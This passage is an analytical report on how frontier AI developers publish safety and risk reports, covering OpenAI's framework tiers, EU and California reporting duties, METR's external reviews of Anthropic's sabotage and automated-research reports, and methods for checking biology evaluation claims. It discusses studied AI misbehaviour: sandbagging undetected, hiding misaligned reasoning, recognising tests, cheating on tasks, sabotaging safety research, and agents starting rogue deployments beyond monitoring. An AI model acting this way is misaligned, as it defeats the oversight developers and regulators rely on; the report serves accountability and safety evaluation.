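Tier 1 in CBRN combines much of what OpenAI's old scorecard called "low" and "medium", so it doesn't restore the early warning that readers lost when OpenAI dropped those levels. The tiers for loss of control are more informative, because the Preparedness Framework has no High or Critical thresholds for this kind of risk apart from self-improvement. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, but regulators can use them to ask specific questions. In its report on Astra, for example, OpenAI should explain whether the model's ability to underperform undetected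 counts as reliably evading detection, and if not, why not.

OpenAI records the results for each covered model in a "Safety and Security Model Report", the EU's term, and says that California calls the same thing a transparency report. It also publishes details in system cards or other reports at launch, so it's unclear which document OpenAI treats as its transparency report. The EU report is mostly confidential and California's is public, so they can't be identical unless OpenAI publishes the whole EU report. OpenAI could clear this up by stating in each system card which legal duties the card is meant to fulfil.

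For models covered by EU law, OpenAI updates the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. Examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, a riskier use or a serious incident. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. No update is necessary if:

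- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

The exception for planned releases spares developers from updating a report that will soon be out of date, but plans can change, as they did for GPT-6.1 Astra. If a developer skips an update because of a planned launch that it later cancels, it should write the update straight away instead of waiting another six months.

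California requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's framework covers internal use only in some cases, which seems narrower than the law. OpenAI also doesn't explain in the framework how it prepares the internal-use summaries for the Office of Emergency Services. It may well send them, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

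### Late and missing reports

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Within days, anyone with a free account could use the model. Google published a card in mid-April, but this first version did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, and fuller results came later.

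In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the transparency commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

The label "experimental" can justify a short card, since results may change before the final release, but not the lack of one, because a dangerous ability is just as useful to an attacker in an experimental model. If Google had finished the necessary tests before the launch, it could have published at least a page with the main results and a list of the tests still running.

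OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025, also without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model. A month later, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT, its safety staff said that GPT-4.1 did not surpass OpenAI's o3 model and introduced no new ways of interacting with a model. OpenAI also published some safety scores for GPT-4.1 on a new website for evaluation results.

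This is a better argument than Google's. If a stronger model has already passed the same tests with the same safeguards, a weaker one probably adds little risk, and a full report on every release would take time away from more important tests. But o3 and its system card came out two days after GPT-4.1, so readers couldn't make the comparison at launch. GPT-4.1 could also process much longer inputs than o3, which might matter for some kinds of misuse. OpenAI could have addressed both points in a short note that named the stronger model, listed the differences and explained why they didn't matter.

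California's law would now make both excuses harder to use. A frontier developer must publish its report before or at deployment, with no exception for models it calls experimental. The law exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model, but a release to the general public would be hard to describe that way. Whether a model counts as "frontier" depends on its training computation, not on how it compares with the company's best product. Developers often keep the amount of computation secret, so if a company publishes no report, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it broke the law or the model fell below the threshold.

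### The four versions compared

The table uses Anthropic's policy for the external reviewer's version, because it sets out the reviewer's access in most detail.

| | Internal version | Regulator's version | External reviewer's version | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Executives, directors and safety staff | The EU's AI Office; California's Office of Emergency Services for internal use | Independent organisations with relevant expertise | Anyone |
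| Evidence | Detailed results, with access to the underlying data | Results and sample outputs in the EU; summaries in California | The full report, usually with answers to follow-up questions | Selected results and summaries |
| Hazardous details, security weaknesses and trade secrets | Included, though some staff may get a redacted version | Included in the EU unless national security law prevents it | Included unless this would break the law or endanger Anthropic's legal rights | Removed or summarised |
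| Definition of harm | The developer's own | The law's | The developer's own | The developer's own, the law's or both |
| Timing | Before the decision it supports | By market entry in the EU; normally every three months in California | Within a week of reaching the board and the trust | At launch for transparency reports; every three to six months for Anthropic's risk reports |
| What the reader can't check | Risks that nobody tested for | Anything the developer left out of its assessment | Evidence that the developer didn't share | Whether the missing material would change the conclusion |

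## Having outsiders review the unpublished version

A developer can show its unpublished report to an independent organisation and let that organisation comment on it publicly. The reviewers assess the written argument, including whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the public version leaves out anything that would change that conclusion. They don't have to test the model themselves, although reviewers who have can compare the report with their own results.

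METR reviewed three of Anthropic's reports between August 2025 and May 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR (2026) published its review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March and its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's first company-wide risk report in May.

| Report | Period of review | METR's view of the conclusion | Main objection |
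|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Agrees | The model might have misaligned goals without writing about them in its reasoning |
| Sabotage, Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 12 March 2026 | Agrees | The alignment tests may miss problems, partly because the model may recognise them as tests |
| Automated research, February 2026 | 6 March to 8 May 2026 | Agrees, but only because of evidence from outside the report | The report's own evidence is too weak |

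### When a review has to happen

None of these reviews was mandatory. Anthropic's duty, described above, covers only significantly redacted reports on models past the threshold for automated AI research. Any of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can find that a report is significantly redacted. But Anthropic decides whether a model has passed the threshold, so it largely controls when the duty begins.

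The trust can now get around this, because on 29 April 2026 Anthropic gave it the power to request a review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers the company selects. It can ask for a review of the whole report or of certain sections, and the result can be public or private.

Both thezvi and The Next Web reported that the trust did not ask for a review of the August 2026 report, and thezvi thinks it should at least do so for the next edition. The August report would have been a good candidate, because Anthropic withheld the specific weaknesses in its monitoring, and an outsider could have said how serious they were.

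OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes outside review of the argument optional. The SAG may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence it receives. These can be specialists in a field like biological risk who know little about AI. The SAG considers their opinions before making its recommendation, but OpenAI doesn't promise to publish them. The experts can therefore influence a launch, but the public may never learn that they objected. Anthropic's reviewers comment publicly, but they receive the report around the time it goes to the board and the trust, after the executives have approved it.

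Anthropic also commissions a third party roughly once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. This review doesn't cover the substance, so the company could pass it even if a report that was on time and properly approved had a faulty argument.

### Choosing the reviewers

Anthropic's reviewers need significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, particularly with how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. These people also must not be related to, living with or in a romantic relationship with anyone at Anthropic.

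The rules on reviewers' income are weaker. Anthropic wants reviewers to have incentives to be candid. For example, their revenue, reputation and success should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a consultancy that earns 80% of its revenue from AI developers might still qualify. A developer that wants a credible review should publish how much the reviewer has earned from it and its competitors in recent years.

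METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But AI companies give it free usage and access to their models, which it also needs for its other research. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, so even a financially independent reviewer can have reason to worry about being invited back.

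Few organisations have the necessary expertise, and none covers every subject. METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report, and says it lacks the relevant expertise in weapons and cybersecurity. One of those sections had the report's highest risk rating. Anthropic's policy allows it to divide a report among several reviewers, provided at least one sees each section. Dividing the report solves the expertise problem, but someone still has to read the whole report to notice when one section contradicts another.

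### Access to documents and staff

Anthropic promises reviewers the full text, apart from rare legal exceptions, and says it expects to spend some time on their follow-up questions. It doesn't promise them raw data or interviews. Reviewers should agree on access to both in writing before they start, because they will have little leverage once they have agreed to publish a review.

For the Opus 4 report, METR received the unredacted drafts, Anthropic's internal critique, samples from its alignment tests and the evidence it had used to conclude that the model was below the autonomy threshold. METR could also speak to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

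METR then asked Anthropic to confirm or deny a list of assumptions, as it had done with OpenAI when evaluating GPT-5. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant capability. Another was that METR knew of every tool or setting needed to get the model's best performance. By answering, the company commits itself to specific facts that a reader of the report might otherwise take for granted. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

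METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately, but METR completed only one interview before publishing. METR found no substantial inconsistencies. If one in ten employees with relevant knowledge could have contradicted an answer, a single randomly chosen interviewee would have had a 90% chance of not being one of them, and METR would have needed to interview 22 for a 90% chance of reaching at least one. Reviewers should therefore choose the interviewees themselves and agree on a minimum number in advance.

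The follow-up questions were more productive. METR asked for more detail on five subjects:

- the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors;
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model;
- the growth in effective compute between models;
- whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning;
- whether any employee had reported concerns about the risk report or the documents it relied on.

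The fourth question led Anthropic to find an error. If developers penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. Anthropic first answered that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had not found the problem in the data.

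For Opus 4.6, METR asked Anthropic for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, in a shared chat channel and in comments on the draft. METR thought Anthropic should have checked whether the model openly reasons about cheating when it faces an impossible task. Anthropic replied that the model generally does, and METR dropped the objection. METR also withdrew a criticism after learning why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. The public can see that METR was satisfied with these answers but can't read the answers themselves.

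For the section on automated research, Anthropic gave METR its internal review, some results from its monitoring of the pace of progress, and the questions from its staff survey. METR also reused Anthropic's answers about Opus 4.6 and sent the company an itemised list of disagreements. METR received only summaries of the conversations in which employees had changed their survey answers, so it couldn't judge for itself how much pressure those employees had been under.

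These arrangements work well when a developer is honest but makes mistakes. They offer much less protection if the developer wants to mislead its reviewers, since it selects the documents they see and writes the answers to their questions. METR, for example, could not directly verify Anthropic's figures for effective compute. A review should list the data that the reviewers checked against original records separately from the data they accepted on trust.

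### Where METR agreed and disagreed

METR classifies its objections as minor, significant or critical, and reserves "critical" for those severe enough to make it reject the report's main conclusion. It raised no critical objections in any of the three reviews.

**Claude Opus 4.** METR agreed that the model was unreliable at very complex tasks, and mostly agreed that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on them. But METR thought some misaligned reasoning might be simple enough to be "instinctual", so the model would never need to write it down. Similarly, the model might recognise a test without mentioning it, which would weaken the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. METR still considered this unlikely, based on experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4.

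**Claude Opus 4.6.** Four months later, METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR expected models to recognise the artificial test scenarios, and pointed to misbehaviour that the tests had not caught. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though it cautioned that the two measurements used different infrastructure and detection methods. METR also found very little evidence in the report for an upper limit on what the model could do autonomously.

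**Automated research.** METR's most critical review concerned Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The claim rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees, which asked whether Opus 4.6could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 45% chance would have given the same answer as one who saw no chance.

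The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. In the table with the most important question, Anthropic asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample and an extra answer option such as "<1% chance".

METR also disputed the reasoning, so a better survey would not have been enough. It argued that AI could speed up progress enormously without full automation, by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans only chose the direction of research. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that AI would automate it before fields like weapons research. METR thought this was likely but unproven, and wanted an argument for it.

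METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and because nobody had credibly reported such automation in months of public use. In the sabotage review, METR similarly wrote that it would have been less confident in its verdict if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

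That kind of evidence isn't available for a model before its release, or for one like Anthropic's Model 2 that only employees use. METR's agreement on Opus 4.6 is therefore a poor guide to how METR would judge an equally well-written report on an unreleased model.

### What the reviews changed

An earlier version of METR's Opus 4 review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic fixed more issues than the difference between these counts, because some of the issues in the published version were new.

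After METR's first review of the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic sent a revised draft that led METR to drop two significant and six minor issues. One significant issue was that Anthropic's central argument focused on misalignment from reinforcement learning, although misalignment could also arise in earlier stages of training. The other was that Anthropic had not said clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

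METR expected only two changes to the section on automated research: correcting the miscounted survey answer described above and adding the word "modest" to the description of the tool improvements. The main criticisms remained because editing the report could not improve the survey itself.

In both 2026 cases, METR reviewed both the original text and the expected revision, published both reviews, and recommended the review of the original to readers. Other reviewers should do the same. If they publish only a review of the corrected report, readers may credit its writers for care that came from the reviewers, and underestimate the errors in reports without outside review.

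Reviewers have less influence over a company's practices. METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% of use to nearly 100%. Anthropic doesn't have to follow such recommendations, and its policy doesn't require it to respond to them. Publishing a reply to each one, with a date for adopting it or a reason for refusing, would make it much easier to see what a review achieved.

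### Fitting a review into the schedule

All three reviews appeared after the models were public. They took 69, 29 and 63 days, while Anthropic's policy is for reviewers to comment within 30. A developer that wanted a comparable review before launch would have to share its report one to two months earlier, when the model might still be changing.

It would be more practical to have outsiders review the company-wide argument between launches and then, for each new model, give a short opinion on whether it still holds. They would already know the evidence, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The executives should receive that opinion before they decide. Anthropic says it will try to have external reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, but that would be after the executives' approval.

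### Who controls publication

Reviewers who see trade secrets usually have to let the company check their text for confidential information. The company could use this check to suppress criticism. The table shows how METR's arrangements have changed.

| Exercise | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4 report, 2025 | Anthropic checked the text, on the informal understanding that this was only to protect confidential information, and changed nothing |
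| The two reviews published in 2026 | Anthropic could veto publication entirely, but did not |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Companies could not veto the report, but could withdraw without public notice and redact their own information |
| METR team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | No prior approval; Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information |

Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including concerns about the company's conduct. The veto in the 2026 reviews did not meet that standard. But Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the reports, so using the veto would have been embarrassing. In the end, METR rephrased one minor point about Opus 4.6's training to reveal less, and nothing in the other review changed.

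METR's Frontier Risk Report is its own assessment, not a commentary on a company's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

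METR wrote its own report, so it could choose which threat to assess and compare evidence from several companies, and didn't have to accept one developer's framing. But any of the four companies could have withdrawn before approving the use of its information, and readers would not have known. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Future agreements should at least allow the reviewer to name any company that withdraws.

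Anthropic went further on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access broadly similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They do not need approval to publish on risks, incidents and safety practices, but Anthropic can redact information such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* adds that Anthropic has contacted other potential evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, and will divide evaluators into three tiers by access and freedom to publish. Reviewers with this much access could check an answer against the company's records themselves.

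A separate METR project used interviews and about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, from mid-August to late October. According to Scripps News, METR estimated that the pace at which Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks had about doubled from a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI's help. METR's staff disagreed with each other on some points, and Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail they could give about their estimates.

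The finding doesn't mean that Anthropic has reached its threshold for automated research. That threshold concerns overall AI progress and uses a different baseline from METR's comparison with the previous year. But the two measures are close enough that Anthropic should explain the difference in its next risk report.

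## Checking whether a published report supports its conclusion

Most readers of a developer's risk documents have only the public version and a few hours. They can't rerun the tests, but they can check whether the published evidence would justify the conclusion if every number were correct. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a 2025 guide for policymakers, breaks this into three questions: what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. For reports on dangerous capabilities, readers need to ask a few more questions.

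### Eight questions for a reader

1. What exactly does the developer claim? "The model can't do this", "we saw no sign that it can" and "it may be able to, but our safeguards are good enough" each need different evidence.
2. Which threat model does each test inform? Look for who the attacker is, what they want to do and which step the model would help with.
3. What result would have changed the verdict, and did the developer decide this before testing?
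4. How hard did the testers push the model? Look for the number of attempts, the tools, and whether they used a version that doesn't refuse.
5. Which humans did the developer compare the model with? Their expertise, tools and time all matter, and they should have taken the same version of the test.
6. How do the scores translate into real-world harm?
7. What did the developer withhold or leave out?
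8. Who checked the work, and how much could they see?

Asking the questions in this order saves time, because a reader can stop at the third if the developer never says which result would have changed its conclusion. In that case the scores alone don't support the conclusion, and better elicitation or a larger human sample wouldn't fix the problem.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed a much more detailed checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks, with 28 criteria and example wording for each. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations. Their example wording for a threat model describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. Developers can omit sensitive details if an independent organisation sees those details and publicly vouches for them. STREAM measures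 only how well a developer reports its tests, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it clearly enough for readers to see its flaws.

**Ruling a capability out.** STREAM's sample wording for thresholds is a good example of how to answer the third question. In it, a fictional developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skills, because the test is easier than the real work. The developer would treat a higher score as only minor evidence of danger and would run more tests.

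A low score is reassuring only if a dangerous model would probably have scored higher. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and the model then scores low on a test. If a dangerous model would be almost as likely to score low as a safe one, the reader's estimate should stay close to 30%.

| Test | Chance that a dangerous model fails | Chance that a harmless model fails | Chance that the model is dangerous after it fails |
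|---|---|---|---|
| Easier than the real task | 5% | 70% | 3% |
| Harder than the real task | 50% | 90% | 19% |

A model that fails an easy test for a dangerous capability almost certainly lacks that capability, but it could well have the capability and still fail a hard test. Developers tend to commission harder tests as models improve, so a failure on the newest test may be weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

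Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks, which are closed questions that a computer can grade, made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks allow comparisons between models and companies, but models soon score close to the maximum, and Epoch AI considers it uncertain what the results imply for actual risk. A reader should therefore look for at least one piece of evidence closer to the threat, such as a trial in which novices do laboratory work.

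A statement like "external experts tested the model" is hard to assess without knowing how much access and information the testers had. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and not much time. It proposes three levels of access that a developer could name in its report. At the lowest level, testers have minimal information about the model and "black-box" access, which lets them use it but not look inside it. At the middle level, they have partial access and substantial information. At the highest, they have "white-box" access to the model's internals and comprehensive information.

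### OpenAI's biology tests for o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3 and o4-mini, published on 16 April 2025, is a good document to practise on. It was the first under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, and its biology section is short enough to read in a few minutes. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) found that neither model reached the High threshold. The biology section describes four written tests.

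| Test | Format | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the five stages of making a biological threat | Written answers, graded by an AI model | None given | Versions that don't refuse scored above 20% at every stage |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 multiple-choice questions | Average of 40% | Every model scored higher |
| ProtocolQA, on errors in laboratory procedures | 108 open-ended questions | 19 scientists with PhDs: median 42%, consensus 54% | Every model scored below 54%, and all but one below 42% |
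| Tacit knowledge, the kind people learn from practice or colleagues | Multiple choice | Experts with PhDs: 63% at the 80th percentile, consensus 80% | No model beat 80%; all but o3-mini, an older model, beat 63% |

OpenAI says that the models are below High, which in biology means meaningful help for novices, but that several tests indicate they are "on the cusp" of giving such help. It had already made the second claim in its card for deep research, an earlier product, so readers can learn little from it about what had changed.

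The threat model concerns novices, but the identifiable comparison groups are experts. OpenAI doesn't describe the people who averaged 40% in virology. A model can be worse than an expert and still help a novice a lot. If a novice would get 15% on ProtocolQA without help and the model gets 40%, the model is below the expert median, but a novice who used its answers would more than double their score. But a novice with the right written answer may still fail in the laboratory.

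OpenAI doesn't say which scores would have put the models at High. Beating the average human in virology can't have been enough for a High rating, because GPT-4o also did so and OpenAI had rated its CBRN risk low. OpenAI writes that the long-form test is reaching saturation, but the result it gives in the text is "above 20%", and it doesn't explain why a score that sounds so low indicates saturation.

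The elicitation was better than in many reports. OpenAI tried custom training, scaffolds and different prompts, and tested versions with no trained refusals. These versions were essential for the long-form test, because the launch versions refused every question about operational planning. But the biology section doesn't give the number of attempts or describe the prompts, so readers can't judge how much higher the true ability might be than the measured one.

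The only model that beat the expert median on ProtocolQA was a version of o3 that didn't refuse and could search the web. OpenAI warns that web access can inflate scores, because a model may look up the answer instead of working it out. That makes it harder to measure reasoning, but someone planning an attack would also have a browser and could use a correct answer from any source. The more worrying configuration is therefore also the more realistic one, unless the model found discussions of the benchmark itself.

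The comparison with the experts is also less precise than it seems. If the 108 questions are a random sample of possible questions, a score of 42% has a margin of error of about nine points. OpenAI's published intervals reflect only the variation between a model's attempts at the same questions, and the company admits they can be too narrow.

OpenAI gave government institutes in the US and the UK early access to test biological capabilities, among other things. In its account of outside assessments, OpenAI summarises what METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a security company, found about autonomy, deception and hacking, but not what the two institutes found about biology, where the verdict was closest.

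These results fit a model just below High or just above it. "We cannot rule out that the models have reached High" would have been easier to defend than a finding that they had not. Three months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution. That was a different system, so the decision doesn't prove the April verdict wrong, but it shows that the margin for error was small.

### Stein-Perlman's criticism and the replies

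In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly didn't support their claims that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. His main complaint was that the companies reported strong results and didn't explain why those results indicated safety. He found this in biology and in cybersecurity:

- Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't "consistently or completely" help with the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. It published results from six multiple-choice tests, without human scores or a result that would have changed its mind.
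- Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, and repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet was the less capable of the two. That doesn't show that Sonnet was below the threshold.
- OpenAI wrote that its models didn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. Its deep research system had solved 70% of them, and the company didn't say how many would be sufficient.

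He overstates OpenAI's o3 biology results when he writes that, apart from the nearly saturated test, they matched or substantially exceeded the expert baseline. Most versions scored below even the median expert on ProtocolQA, and none reached the experts' consensus score on tacit knowledge. But his main point doesn't depend on this claim, because OpenAI didn't explain how it had weighed the high scores against the low ones.

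Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies underestimated their models by testing them poorly. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the two figures weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its AI research test, which rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman admitted that he picked the examples selectively, because outsiders can't see enough to study elicitation systematically.

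He was unsure how much any of this mattered. He didn't expect test results to influence companies' safeguards or launches much, and doubted that they informed governments much. One commenter found his position circular, because he had called good evaluations better than nothing without saying who decides which ones are good.

Other commenters disagreed about whether the results understated or overstated what the models could do. One claimed that Claude Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown security flaws, and that testers who couldn't get it to do so lacked skill. Another defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that the tests don't require a model to remember a large project or keep learning as people do at work. A model could therefore do well on a test and still be of limited use to an attacker.

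Both commenters could be right. Poor elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is, and artificial tests can make it look more dangerous, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Stein-Perlman's most modest request is therefore his most convincing. He wanted companies to publish their results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their minds, which requires no new experiments.

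His doubt that the results influence decisions now looks too strong, at least for the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI paused some work on Astra after inconclusive tests. Epoch AI judged that Anthropic was largely justified in activating its ASL-3 protections, even though the biology tests left considerable uncertainty.

### What systematic studies found

Stein-Perlman chose examples that supported his argument. Several studies have since scored reports against fixed criteria, which makes it harder to overlook what developers do well.

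*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers scored whether each report fully met, partly met or failed each criterion. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting independently, and then all three discussed every judgement. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

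| Report | Best-reported test: criteria at least partly met | Another test |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 (ProtocolQA) | 8 of 22 (long-form questions) |
| Claude 4 | 11 of 23 | No separate count given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 | No separate count given |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one of the three reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. Reed and colleagues conclude that developers could improve quickly by copying each other's best practices. For example, only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test, and only the other two developers gave human scores. Some of these human scores were already in published papers, but information that readers have to find elsewhere doesn't count under STREAM.

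No developer met the other seven criteria. None published a sample question, described its elicitation in full or specified what would have proved its conclusion wrong. These gaps matter more than the total number of criteria met, because they concern how difficult the tests were, how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's capabilities and how it reached its conclusion.

A missing detail about a test can hide a difference between models, as happened with the virology test. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no better. OpenAI had used a version in which the models had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the test, later gave both models its recommended version, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been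 saturated.

Reed and colleagues also added human scores to Google DeepMind's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. In virology, however, the experts had taken a harder version of the test than the model had, as the study discloses. This difference makes the model look better than it should, and it shows why the fifth question is whether both took the same test.

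The study covers only three reports, chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. Other companies published less. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded that Meta gave minimal detail and no quantitative results for its tests of chemical, biological and similar risks.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) looks at the circumstances around tests, while STREAM focuses on the tests themselves. It scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside organisations, on nine components. A component got 2 points if the report covered it comprehensively, 1 if minimally and 0 if not at all. The average was 0.86.

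| Component | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for the methods | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity, such as conflicts of interest and payment | 0.15 |

Readers could usually learn what evaluators did, but rarely how much time and access they had or who paid them. Only seven of the 20 reports specified access or resources, and none indicated when its findings would go out of date. Four Google DeepMind documents had average scores between 0.56 and 1.44, so a company's next report may be less thorough than its last.

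Governance frameworks did little to fill the gaps. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 of them, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies, and found that eight called for disclosure about integrity and only two about access and resources. In ten interviews, experts told them that evaluators currently use the reports more than policymakers do, partly because policymakers lack the time and technical background.

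Like STREAM, the study scored only disclosure, so a report that said there had been no review and justified this would have received full marks for that component. The three-point scale is also coarse, and the sample mixes detailed system cards with general technical papers.

*From Claims to Compliance*, a study by Mahule at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, checked individual claims instead of whole reports. It collected 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment and rated how well the documents supported them.

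| Claims | Well supported | Unsubstantiated | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 | 38.1% | 20.1% | 41.8% |
| Safety claims only | 26.3% | 28.1% | 45.6% |

The 38.1% figure can't show how many of OpenAI's or Anthropic's claims have good support, because the claims it covers come from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford, not from the launch reports of frontier developers. The gap between safety claims and other claims is more interesting, and someone could use the same method to check for it in system cards.

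*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, examines a June 2026 launch report in depth and compares it with four earlier Anthropic system cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula assessed the documentation and did not test the models.

Outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because the results depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Simula found the same problem at the other companies. It also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with others and whether test questions had leaked into the training data, although Anthropic had stopped disclosing some of those details.

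Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic reported setbacks under a reassuring headline. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at handling self-harm risks and at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. Yet Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, described the level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8.

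Both statements can be true, because an overall score combines many behaviours and one can get much worse while the total barely moves. A sevenfold increase also means little without the starting rate, which Simula's summary doesn't give. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% of tasks is very different from a rise from 10% to 70%. A careful reader should find the starting rate and the results for each behaviour in the overall score, and focus on behaviours that would weaken other evidence. Sabotage of safety research is one of them, because developers increasingly use models to help test successor models.

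Alignment results should be read more sceptically than their headlines suggest. A capability test can prove that a model can do something, while an alignment test is meant to show that a model won't do something in situations the testers may not have thought of. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are generally not good enough to rule out a harmful capability or behaviour, and warns that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

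### Whether reports have improved since mid-2025

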